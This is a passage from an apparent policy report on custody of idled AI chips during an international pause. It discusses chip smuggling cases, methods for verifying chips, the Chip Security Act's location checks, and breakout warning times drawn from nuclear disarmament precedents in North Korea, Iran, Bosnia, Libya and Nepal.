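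These schemes relied on buying chips and disguising their destination rather than breaking into data centers. New chips would be harder to buy during a pause, so the same networks would probably turn to the idled stock. Unlike ordinary burglars, they could offer an owner or a dishonest guard a ready buyer.

Some chips would also be out of reach when custody began. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for governments to follow. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the smuggled chips in China could complete about 50 training runs of 10^26 operations simultaneously in 90 days. The Chinese government could probably find many of these chips, since dealers there sell them openly. But it would have to admit to American inspectors that the chips had entered in violation of American law, so an agreement would need some form of amnesty for chips declared by a deadline.

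### Owners and false servers

An owner already has the building, the technicians and the keys. In a sealed hall, the owner can gain simply by turning the accelerators on. The owner could also use some of the chips elsewhere and leave fakes in their place to keep the count right, which is called substitution.

The Supermicro case shows how well substitution can work on equipment that nobody expects to see running. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring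 2025.

Supermicro's compliance team checked on the buyer. The indictment alleges that the defendants and their partners then displayed thousands of nonworking replica servers in rented warehouses, including for an audit in August 2025. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that they controlled the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had room for all the servers. KEYT, a California television station, reports that one auditor received photos and videos of the replicas while enjoying entertainment that the buyer paid for.

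The replicas were brought out again in December 2025 for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Prosecutors say the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, helped put serial numbers on them and made false statements to the Commerce officer. The warehouse's surveillance cameras had recorded the preparations. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and says the accused deceived it.

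If the allegations are correct, the auditors saw boxes, labels and a plausible number of machines. They could have exposed the fraud by choosing one server and switching it on. Custodians of idled accelerators face the same danger whether the machines are sealed in place or moved to a depot, because the hardware is supposed to stay off in both cases.

Smugglers can also mislead inspectors with real servers. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data center to satisfy inspectors, then shipped the chips to China. The inspectors had apparently seen genuine, working chips, but they needed seals for their findings to remain valid after they left.

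A mismatch between records can also have several explanations. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inspections found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI. The other 50,000 or so might have been in storage or at other sites. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) writes only that the company may have smuggled some chips into China.

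### Testing whether the chips are real

Checking serial numbers is the cheapest method, and comparing them with the manufacturer's sales records would reveal invented ones. But printed labels can be moved to other hardware, and the Supermicro case suggests that people will do this if enough money is at stake.

Weighing is nearly as quick, but it cannot distinguish accelerators from metal plates of the same weight. An X-ray would be harder to fool because it can show whether the boards carry processors and memory, though not whether they work.

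The most convincing check is to power up a random sample. Inspectors would choose a tray, disconnect it from outside networks and attach their own computer. Recent Nvidia accelerators contain a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer installs. The inspectors would send a random number, the accelerator would sign it with the key, and the inspectors would verify the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Because the number is new each time, replaying an earlier answer would not work.

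They should then give the accelerator a calculation it has not run before and measure the time and power it takes. A dummy board would fail at once, and an older, slower chip with a false label would take too long. This second test matters because the first depends on an American company's certificates, which Chinese inspectors may not trust. CNAS also warns that manufacturers do not usually design such security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

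Inspectors could save a great deal of work by testing about 44 single trays, chosen at random from the whole site, instead of the 43 racks in the earlier sampling calculation. They would have the same chance of finding 72 false racks, because the share of false trays equals the share of false racks. Each tray would draw roughly 6 or 7 kilowatts, so a bench with a power supply and a small cooling unit could replace a full test bay. Manufacturers test trays before they assemble a rack, so the equipment should already exist.

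In a sealed hall, this test should happen during the first count, while the racks are still powered on. If the chips move to a depot, it should happen after they arrive, because crews and drivers will have had a chance to swap them. Testing a final sample before release would also protect the depot's keeper from an owner who claims that the depot returned fake chips.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

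Several American lawmakers want exported chips to help reveal where they are. One method is to measure how long a signal takes to travel from a server at a known place to the chip and back. Since the signal cannot exceed a certain speed, the time sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometers away by that route. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 kilometers) and says a software update could add the method to existing chips.

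CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports critics' fears that users could fake a chip's location with proxies or artificial delays. If the chip must sign each reply, though, a delay can only make it appear farther away. A smuggler would instead have to extract the chip's key or interfere with the server that measures the reply time. A government could do either, but both are much harder than changing an internet address.

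The method is far less useful for idled chips. An accelerator has no battery or radio of its own, and without power it cannot receive a signal or sign and send a reply. The server would get no reply from a chip in a sealed rack or from one being smuggled. During a pause, every honest owner's chips would be silent, so a missing signal would not prove diversion. CSIS makes a similar point about ordinary data centers, where large operators rarely run all their chips at once.

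A location check could reveal a theft if the thief turned the chip on and connected it to the internet. A careful thief would stay offline, as many legitimate secure data centers do. The check is also not accurate enough to detect local theft, since an accelerator moved from a sealed hall to a warehouse across town would stay within the same 80 kilometers. A battery-powered tracker can report from a building without power, but a thief can remove it from the rack or crate.

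CNAS describes a stronger feature, "offline licensing", under which a chip stops working once it has used up its license. A stolen chip would then be of little use, much as in Buterin's proposal, even if it never went online. The idled stock does not have this feature, and the Chip Security Act would not require it. The bill expressly states that it should not be read as requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip's operation.

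Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the original version allowed 180 days to put location verification in place. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), inspections, company attestations or location signals would all be acceptable.

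The semiconductor industry's trade association has called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since CSIS cites estimates of less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers.

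In early December 2026, the Act was not yet law. Negotiators were considering it for the annual defense bill, and on December 3 Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The inspection option may be more useful to a custodian than the signals, because people can examine a chip that has no power. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner would have time to stage what inspectors see. The Act would also cover only chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. It could give inspectors a better list of chips in Malaysia or the Gulf before a pause began, but a Chinese inspector would learn nothing from it about accelerators that had never left the United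 States.

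## When the host government takes the chips back

A host government that wants its accelerators back can take them openly. It can send police to the gate, tell the inspectors to leave and announce that the pause no longer binds it. Custody cannot prevent such a breakout, but it can make one slower and easier to notice.

Warning time is the interval between the first visible breach and useful operation. If a government needs 60 days to get a site running and its rival notices the attempt after ten, the rival has 50 days to respond. The Washington Institute, a think tank, argued similarly that Iran's breakout time has to be long enough both to detect a breakout and to bring the country back into compliance, and that disputes over what happened can take several months.

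What counts as "useful operation" depends on what the government wants to do with the chips. It needs one working data hall to run existing models, but a whole site for a large training run.

### North Korea's sealed reactor

North Korea's nuclear center at Yongbyon had a small reactor, a plant that made its fuel, and a reprocessing plant that could extract plutonium from the used fuel. In October 1994, North Korea promised the United States that it would freeze all three, and two larger reactors under construction, in return for fuel oil and two modern reactors. IAEA inspectors sealed the equipment and remained at the site. According to the IAEA, they had 15 cameras running continuously and could make surprise inspections within an hour.

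About 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in a pond near the Yongbyon reactor, in canisters that an American team had packed. Hecker (2004), in *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Facilities in North Korea*, estimated that the rods contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, or at least three significant quantities.

The freeze held for eight years and probably kept the reactor from making nearly 50 kilograms of plutonium, at about 6 kilograms a year. But the seals covered only the plant that North Korea had declared. In October 2002, the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment program. Baker found that the older IAEA system had the same weakness elsewhere, since it concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

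The consortium supplying the fuel oil then suspended deliveries. North Korea said it would restart its plant and first asked the IAEA to remove the seals and cameras. When the agency asked for talks instead, North Korean staff cut the seals, covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. The dates below come mainly from the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) and its *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

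| Date | Event | Days after the first seals were cut |
|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2002 | North Korea announces the end of the freeze | −9 |
| December 21 | Staff cut most of the seals at the reactor | 0 |
| December 24 | Staff finish removing seals at the reprocessing plant | 3 |
| December 31 | Scheduled departure of the last two inspectors | 10 |
| Mid-January 2003 | Reprocessing of the rods begins, by North Korea's account | About 25 |
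| February 27 | The United States confirms that the reactor is running | 68 |
| April 9 | The UN Security Council expresses concern | 109 |
| End of June | Reprocessing ends, by North Korea's account | About 190 |

The seals and cameras worked, in that the IAEA learned of the first breach on the day it happened. North Korea also told the inspectors that the reactor would restart within one to two months, which was roughly correct.

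Once the inspectors had left, outsiders learned much less. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, praised North Korea for keeping the reactor idle, and a day later his spokesman confirmed that it had restarted, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Restarts Reactor At Nuclear Plant* (2003). The IAEA could not confirm the restart without inspectors at the site. The Institute for Science and International Security's *March 2003 Satellite Photos of Yongbyon Facilities* (2003) describes a steam plume at the reactor but no obvious activity at the reprocessing plant. If North Korea's account is true, that plant was then extracting plutonium from the rods.

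The rods were the more urgent danger. The reactor would have needed more than a year to make 8 kilograms of plutonium, whereas North Korea could have extracted that much from the rods by early March if it worked at a steady pace. When Hecker visited in January 2004, he concluded that the rods had left the pond and that North Korea had most likely extracted the plutonium. Under the 1994 deal, the rods were to go abroad only after major parts for the new reactors began to arrive, and none ever did.

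A sealed data hall is more like North Korea's spent-fuel pond than its reactor, because finished, valuable chips stay next to the equipment that can use them. North Korea also shows that early warning is not much use without a plan for responding. The Security Council took 109 days to express concern, and by then the reactor had been running for at least 41 days.

### Iran's centrifuges in Hall B

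The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on removal as well as seals. Its main target was centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*, Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from more than 19,000 to 6,104, which meant removing about 13,000.

Iran began removing centrifuges after October 18, 2015, and finished by January 16, 2016. In the first month, it removed about 147 centrifuges of its main type a day from one hall at Natanz, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* (2015). The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that the surplus centrifuges from Natanz and their pipework were in Hall B of the same plant, under continuous monitoring. Hall B was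 in effect a very conveniently located depot on Iran's own soil.

In July 2016, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that Iran could restore its earlier enrichment capacity within 45 days. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, called this plausible in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, noting that Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges over the years and that the stored ones were intact.

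A simple model in *Coming Up Short* (2026) assumes a much slower pace of two cascades, or about 340 centrifuges, a month. Iran starts with 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and needs about 1,000 kilograms to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units, or SWU. Each additional kilogram of low-enriched uranium takes 4.7 SWU, and the final step to weapons grade takes another 1,000:

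700 × 4.7 + 1,000 = 4,290 SWU

The centrifuges that Iran was allowed to keep running provided about 5,000 SWU a year. The figures below are based on 1 SWU a year for each of the 13,000 stored machines, which slightly understates their capacity because about 1,000 of them were a better type.

| What happens to the 13,000 centrifuges | Months to enough uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|
| They stay installed | 3 |
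| Iran reinstalls them within 45 days | 3.5 |
| Iran reinstalls them in 90 days, the time it took to remove them | 4 |
| Iran reinstalls two cascades a month | 9 |

Storage in Hall B therefore added between two weeks and six months. The model also includes time for rearranging the cascades, which brings the slowest case close to the one-year breakout time the US government had promised. If Salehi was right, though, most of the added time disappeared.

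Putting thousands of machines back would have been hard to hide from inspectors who visited regularly, which was another benefit of Hall B that these figures don't include. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* says that other countries would probably have detected such a dash before it succeeded, and that secret sites are the greater risk.

The value of storage also fell as Iran's machines improved. In February 2022, negotiators were trying to revive the deal that the United States had left in 2018. JINSA (2022), an American advocacy group, calculated that a revived deal would leave 5,060 old centrifuges running and put 3,068 machines in storage. Most of the stored machines were newer, so together they would have had the capacity of at least 9,181 old ones. JINSA put the breakout time at 6.5 months. JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges* reports that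 David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, and his colleagues recommended destroying the advanced machines instead of storing them.

Destroying the centrifuges would not have restored the original one-year breakout time either. By 2025 Iran was installing about six cascades a month, three times the pace assumed in modeling the original deal, and its newer machines each did about six times as much enrichment work as the old ones. *Coming Up Short* estimates that even if Iran gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium, it would need only six or seven months to produce enough material for a bomb, provided it could obtain new machines quickly. Accelerators are harder to replace because few companies can make them, but a government can learn to reinstall racks faster.

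### How the record in Iran came apart

From July 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one at a time, each time leaving room for negotiation. It never made the sudden dash that these calculations describe. In February 2021 it stopped letting the IAEA see recordings from the cameras installed under the deal, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of those cameras.

The cameras had also covered the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts. Without the cameras, the IAEA could no longer tell how many centrifuges existed, and counting the installed ones gave little indication of the total. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert who considered stealth more important than speed, told Exchange Monitor that neither the IAEA nor other governments knew how many centrifuges Iran had in storage.

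In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Natanz and other Iranian nuclear sites. The strikes damaged a great deal of equipment, but they also ended the remaining monitoring, and the last inspectors left soon afterwards. Vice President J.D. Vance admitted that he did not know where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

In 2026 the IAEA's chief said that a new deal gave inspectors access, as Kelly reported, but access alone cannot replace the missing years of monitoring records. Inspectors can count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but centrifuges made or moved after the cameras stopped may be somewhere else.

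A host government could gradually weaken a pause on AI chips in the same way. It might switch off the data link, citing maintenance, then delay a visit, then ask to open a few halls for hospitals. Warning time would then have no clear start. An agreement could therefore specify what counts as a breach, such as 48 hours without data from a site followed by a refusal to admit inspectors. Other governments would then have a date from which to act, even if they disagreed about the host's intentions.

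### The collection points around Sarajevo

A depot with foreign guards might seem safer than a sealed hall monitored by cameras. The United Nations used guarded depots for heavy weapons in Bosnia, where Bosnian Serb forces had surrounded Sarajevo and were shelling it. In February 1994, after a mortar shell killed 68 people at a market, NATO threatened air strikes unless the heavy weapons around the city were withdrawn or placed under UN control. The Bosnian Serbs moved many of their remaining guns and tanks to collection points, where UN peacekeepers watched over them. Most of these points were on land the Bosnian Serbs controlled.

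On August 5, 1994, Bosnian Serb soldiers took a tank, two armored personnel carriers and an anti-aircraft gun from a weapons collection point at Ilidža. The Ukrainian peacekeepers there could not stop them. NATO aircraft attacked a Bosnian Serb armored vehicle near Sarajevo the same day, and the soldiers returned the weapons.

In May 1995, Bosnian Serb forces took weapons from the collection points again and ignored an order to return them. NATO bombed ammunition stores near their headquarters at Pale. This time the Serb forces responded by seizing more than 300 peacekeepers and chaining some of them to likely bombing targets. NATO stopped bombing, and the UN soon abandoned the collection points.

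In both cases the weapons needed no reinstallation, so there was almost no warning time, but the responses differed. In 1994, NATO already had aircraft overhead and permission to use them, so it could act within hours. In 1995, the guards, who were supposed to deter a seizure, gave the Bosnian Serbs a way to stop the bombing.

Foreign guards at an AI depot would face the same danger, although North Korea did let its inspectors go home. Even a few hundred guards could not hold a building against the host's army, and their own governments might hesitate to respond while they were inside. A small team that can leave quickly, with sensors that keep transmitting after it has gone, seems a better choice than a large garrison.

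### What a depot at home adds

The table below applies the earlier restart estimates to a breakout at a site of 100,000 accelerators. The host can skip the inspectors' checks, but this saves only about a day because the checks mostly overlap with other work. The last column adds the 47 days that 100,000 recent accelerators would need for a training run of 10^27 operations.

| Where the racks are | Time until the whole site is running | Time until the run is finished |
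|---|---|---|
| Sealed in their data hall | 13 to 60 days | 60 to 107 days |
| Depot at home, old hall still available | 30 to 128 days | 77 to 175 days |
| Depot at home, old hall gone | About six months, if another prepared site exists | Nearly eight months |

Storing the chips in a depot delays their reuse by 17 to 68 days if the old hall is still ready to take them back. Only the slow depot estimate leaves much more time than the 109 days the Security Council needed in 2003, so governments that want to stop a run would have to agree on a response before the pause begins.

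The low estimates are probably a better guide to a breakout than the high ones. A government with a secret plan can train crews, stock spare parts and keep a hall ready under the pretext of preparing for a lawful restart. It can also put all its best crews on one site, so the shortage of technicians that would slow a lawful restart would not slow a breakout.

A saved training run could shorten the interval further. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort of enriching it to weapons grade, so a stock of 20% material is a large head start. Similarly, if a company had completed 90% of a 10^27 run before the stop order and kept the files, it could finish the rest in less than five days. Keeping the drives that hold those files in another country could therefore add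 more warning time than moving the racks to a depot at home.

Besides adding reinstallation time, a home depot gives a clearer signal that the host is taking the chips back. At a sealed site, the host can blame an open rack on a leak, a fire or a repair, and use the chips where they are. At a depot, it has to load the chips onto 139 trucks and drive them to a building with enough power and cooling. Satellites can see the trucks, and waste heat shows when the racks are running. Unless the host had already asked for permission, it would have no honest explanation for both the trucks and the heat.

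The value of a longer warning time depends on how the rival responds to a breakout. The easiest response is to restart its own chips, which ends the pause and restarts the race. If both sides have similar depots, reinstallation delays them equally, and the side that broke out leads by however long the other took to decide. A longer warning time doesn't remove that lead, but it gives governments more chance to negotiate or to stop the breakout.

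If the government only wants to run existing models, a depot adds only about five days of delay, which hardly justifies moving 1,389 racks.

### Libya and depots abroad

Libya gave up its equipment altogether. In December 2003, it announced that it would end its secret nuclear weapons program, which had bought centrifuge parts from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. On January 27, 2004, an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including centrifuge parts, to Tennessee. In March, a ship carried away more than 1,000 tonnes of additional equipment. Libya then had no equipment left to seize, and would have had to buy or build everything again to resume the program.

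Libya was an easy case, however. It had never got an enrichment plant working, and it badly wanted an end to sanctions. It also gave up its equipment with no promise of getting it back, whereas the owners of idled accelerators expect to use them again. The outcome did not encourage other countries to follow Libya's example. When NATO countries bombed Libya in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 bargain as a way of disarming a country before attacking it.

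Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran kept its surplus centrifuges at home but reduced its low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, largely by shipping the excess abroad. When the deal broke down, the centrifuges were still in the country, but Iran had to produce the uranium again. An AI agreement could copy this by sending an essential part of each site abroad, though the part would have to be hard to replace.

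A depot abroad would add warning time mainly because it is across a border. To recover the chips, their home government would have to either persuade another government to release them or send troops to seize them. Distance alone would add little. The racks from one site weigh about 1,900 tonnes without crates, and a large cargo aircraft can carry about 100 tonnes, so perhaps 25 flights could bring them back.

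That other government becomes the new host and could seize the chips itself. One safeguard is to choose a country that could not run them. A depot with two million accelerators in 72-chip racks would hold about 27,800 racks, which would need some 3.6 gigawatts to run, roughly twice Mongolia's peak electricity demand. A country without the power, data halls and technicians could sell the chips or hold them for ransom, but it could not quickly start a large training run.

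Legal ownership of the stored chips also matters. In 2016, Heinonen objected that Iran had placed some of its heavy water, a material used in certain reactors, in Oman while keeping title to it. He argued that uranium kept abroad in the same way still counts as part of a country's inventory unless the country sells it or transfers ownership. Chip owners would surely want to keep title, so the agreement would have to say plainly that ownership gives no right to immediate return. Otherwise, a friendly keeper could return the chips on request and claim that it had only respected private property.

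### Siting chips within a rival's reach

Plan A applies this idea to working data centers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's centers. The staff would presumably destroy the chips before they could be seized, so neither side would have them. Kokotajlo thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centers near Washington. He also suggests remote kill switches, but chips made before the deal would not have them.

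Placing idled chips this way would make breakout very difficult. Mongolia lies between China and Russia, so American aircraft could not reach a depot there without crossing the airspace of one or the other. But the same location would let China or Russia block a lawful return. China could ship its chips home from Canada's coasts without crossing US territory, but the US Navy and Air Force would be watching. Each side would depend on a rival's restraint to recover chips worth many billions of dollars.

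When the interviewer doubted that Canadians would accept the risk of hosting data centers, Kokotajlo replied that the parties could choose any willing country, and that many might want the money and influence. He conceded that hosting would also give these countries the ability to destroy the data centers. A depot would offer a host fewer jobs than a working data center and less influence over how AI develops, so governments might have to pay the host more in cash.

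Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises three objections to threatening to destroy a cheating country's data centers. The cheat might finish its work before anyone noticed, or fly in troops to defend the sites. Its rival might also hold back for fear of losing its own data centers in retaliation, and much of its economy with them. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking under nuclear deterrence could here stop it from punishing a violation.

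The first and third objections are weaker for chips in storage. Crated racks need weeks of visible work before they can run a forbidden job, whereas a working data center can switch to one in minutes. Destroying idle chips would also do much less economic harm than shutting down a working economy, because idle chips earn nothing. The rival would still be tempted to recover its own chips and join the race instead. The danger of troops also remains, and Forethought's suggestion that neither side keep forces near its own sites would apply equally well to depots.

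A footnote in the same critique describes a problem with how Plan A would divide stored computing power. Countries would keep some computing power in "cold storage", outside the threat of destruction, in the proportions they held before the deal: 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. By 2040, their shares of all computing power would be 35%, 20% and 45%. If each side then destroyed the other's exposed data centers, the United States would go from having less than twice China's computing power to ten times as much.

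Stored chips would therefore determine which country led if the agreement collapsed, even if they were old and few compared with the ones in use. China would have good reason to object to large depots on American soil. It might ask that the two countries store equal amounts at home, measured in H100-equivalents, and that the American surplus be held abroad. The United States would probably regard that as giving away its lead.

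### Five large targets

The objection that depots make chips easier to take or destroy applies less to the host government than to a foreign army or a rebel force. A state that controls its territory can enter a hundred data centers almost as easily as five depots, and it needs only one or two sites to start a large run. A foreign army or rebel force, however, could capture a fifth of the ten million accelerators in the earlier example by taking a single depot.

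Destruction is a more serious problem. If each side kept its idled chips in five depots at home, a side with accurate missiles could destroy most of the other's stored computing power in one night while keeping its own. Some people might welcome this vulnerability as a deterrent to breakout, but it would also give each side a reason to strike first, particularly if it suspected that the other was about to leave the agreement.

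Using more and smaller depots would reduce the danger with a modest increase in inspection work. Twenty depots would each hold 500,000 accelerators, or 5% of the stock. On the earlier assumptions, monthly inspections would take about 6,200 inspector-days a year, compared with 3,500 for five depots and 9,800 for 100 large sealed sites. Placing the depots far from cities would also limit how many people a strike could kill.

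Even well-spaced depots could cause a false alarm in a crisis. A government that expected an air strike would want to move its chips out of the depots and scatter them, and its rival would see trucks leaving at night, as it would in a breakout. An agreement could name reserve depots in advance and let the host move crates there in an emergency, with the seals intact and the location trackers on. If the trucks went anywhere else, or the trackers stopped transmitting, the rival would have much better grounds for treating the move as a breakout.

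## Arrangements between sealing and removal

A custodian could choose an arrangement between sealing every rack in place and moving them all to a depot. It could remove from each rack a few parts it needs to run, lock the chips in storage on the owner's site, or seal the large sites and empty the small ones.

### Removing a few necessary parts

The ideal part to remove would be small, scarce and hard to replace, and the accelerators would be useless without it. In a 72-accelerator rack, the compute trays come closest, but removing them means removing the accelerators. The other candidates all have drawbacks. The table below gives counts for a site with 100,000 accelerators, and its last column is a rough judgment.

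| Part | Number at the site | What the accelerators can do without it | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shelves | 11,100 | Nothing | Fairly easy: several companies make them |
| Switch trays inside the racks | 12,500 | Run models, and train less efficiently | Hard: they use Nvidia's own switch chips |
| Wiring cartridges inside the racks | 5,600 | The same | Hard, and refitting them may cause faults |
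| Network switches between racks | Several thousand | Run models, and train small ones within a rack | Moderate: there are several suppliers |
| Compute trays | 25,000 | Nothing, since they contain the accelerators | Very hard |

Power shelves convert the building's electricity to the direct current that the rack uses. A rack cannot run without them, but a competent electrician could connect another supply. Switches are harder to replace, but removing them has less effect. Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Accelerators with only slow links can therefore, in practice, only run models. To prevent large training runs, a custodian would have to remove both the switch trays in the racks and the switches of the site's general network, because accelerators in a rack without switch trays can still communicate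 through the general network.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes grouping chips into fixed "pods", with fast connections inside each pod and very limited ones to the outside. Removing only the switches between racks would make existing racks similar to pods. But this would not satisfy the MIRI draft's limit on training, because a single rack can reach that limit in about two months.

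The limited effect of removing switches could be useful in a long pause. Barnett points out that powering chips off also ends the income from running existing models, which makes restraint much more expensive. Governments could later let owners run approved models on racks without switches, though inspectors would have to check what was running. If existing models were themselves dangerous, the racks would still need seals on their power supply.

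A model's weights could also be divided between two places so that neither can run it alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this would take one to five years to develop. The arrangement would fail if anyone had kept a complete copy or could train a substitute for the missing part.

Spare parts are the main weakness of removing switches. A cheat who wanted to run 72 racks would need 648 switch trays, only about 5% of the number at this one site. Even fewer might be enough, because every accelerator in a rack links to all nine trays, so a rack missing some trays could in principle still run at lower speed. Inspectors would therefore have to count spares at data centers, server makers and repair shops. The US government could also probably obtain new switch trays sooner than the Chinese government could, because Nvidia is an American company.

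If a crew can remove the switch trays from ten racks a day while an inspector watches, removing them all adds 139 inspector-days to the 69 needed to seal the racks. It doesn't reduce the number of later visits, because the accelerators are still on site and could be stolen. Refitting the trays delays a lawful restart by only a day or two if extra crews do it hall by hall. How much their removal delays a breakout depends on where the trays are kept. If each weighs 20 kilograms when packed, all 12,500 weigh 250 tonnes, which three large cargo aircraft could carry abroad.

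### The disablement of Yongbyon

In 2007 and 2008, North Korea removed parts that its Yongbyon nuclear center needed to operate but kept them on site. It had shut the center again in July 2007, more than four years after the 1994 freeze collapsed. A few months later, its workers began to disable the center under American supervision, so that a restart would be harder but still possible.

After visiting North Korea in February 2008, Siegfried Hecker listed 12 disablement steps in a report published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008). Workers had cut pipes in the reactor's cooling loop, removed the inside of its cooling tower, and taken furnaces and lathes out of the fuel plant. At the reprocessing plant, they had cut two of the four steam lines and removed the motors that moved and cut up spent fuel. Photographs in the James Martin Center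 for Nonproliferation Studies' *2008* show motors wrapped in clear plastic in the plant's own storage building.

Hecker estimated that North Korea would need 6 to 12 months to restart everything, or 12 to 18 months if it also finished unloading the reactor and gave up its unused fuel. The unused fuel mattered more than most of the machinery. Bending the unused rods would have added several months to a restart, and selling them about a year, but North Korea would do neither without further American concessions. It also slowed the unloading of the reactor from 80 rods a day to 30, complaining that the other countries were late delivering promised aid.

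In September 2008, North Korea began to reverse the disablement and barred inspectors from the reprocessing plant, although PBS (2008) reported that IAEA seals remained on the spent fuel. Arms Control Wonk's *North Koreans Reverse Disablement, Kinda* (2008) judged the reversal quite limited in substance. Disablement work then continued until April 14, 2009, when the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. Pyongyang rejected the condemnation nine hours later, according to Hecker's *How did North Korea get the bomb* (2009). It also expelled the monitors; Arms Control Wonk counted three from the IAEA and four from the United States.

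By June 13, North Korea said it had reprocessed more than a third of its spent fuel. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimated that the whole load would take four to six months. At the faster pace, a third would take about 40 days, leaving only 20 of the 60 days since the expulsion for refitting the plant, which Hecker had expected to take months. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Nikitin, 2009) reports that North Korea later said it had finished all 8,000 rods by the end of August. If these claims are true, storing the motors on site delayed reprocessing by about three weeks.

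The reactor stayed shut much longer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, North Korea demolished the reactor's cooling tower in June 2008 and did not announce a restart until April 2013, when experts expected the work to take another six months. Some of that delay may have been deliberate, since North Korea had also turned to enriching uranium.

Locking switch trays in a room beside the data hall would add little warning time, as with the motors in plastic. Removing parts would add much warning time only if the host could not reach them, had no spares and could not make more. The Yongbyon agreement also did not allow maintenance on the disabled equipment, so a restart became harder the longer the shutdown lasted. This was welcome for a plutonium plant, but owners who expect their racks back would want the right to maintain them.

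### A locked store on the owner's site

Technicians could pull out the compute trays and lock them in shipping containers on the same site. The owner would keep possession of the chips, which would never travel by road and could not run while packed. At 20 pallets to a container, the 25,000 trays would fill about 80 containers.

After a ten-year civil war in Nepal between the government and Maoist rebels, the United Nations monitored weapons that stayed in the Maoists' camps. The terms are in the *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (2006), which is in the PA-X database of peace agreements. The Maoists put their weapons in white containers at seven main camps, behind a fence and under floodlights. The UN supplied a single lock for each container, but the Maoist commander of each camp kept the key. UN staff watched the containers by camera around the clock from an office in the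 camp, and a device on each door recorded every opening. If anyone opened a door without first switching off the alarm, sirens sounded in both the UN office and the commander's office.

The Nepal Army stored an equal number of weapons under the same rules, with its own key. This helped make the arrangement acceptable because the Maoists were not the only side giving something up. The UN mission had no power to enforce the rules, as UNMIN (2009) explained when newspapers described it as in charge of the camps. Its head still told the Security Council in January 2011 that weapons monitoring had been "strikingly successful" and that violations were rare. She gave much of the credit to the two armies' self-discipline and to a joint committee that settled disputes (UN Security Council, *6465th meeting*, 2011).

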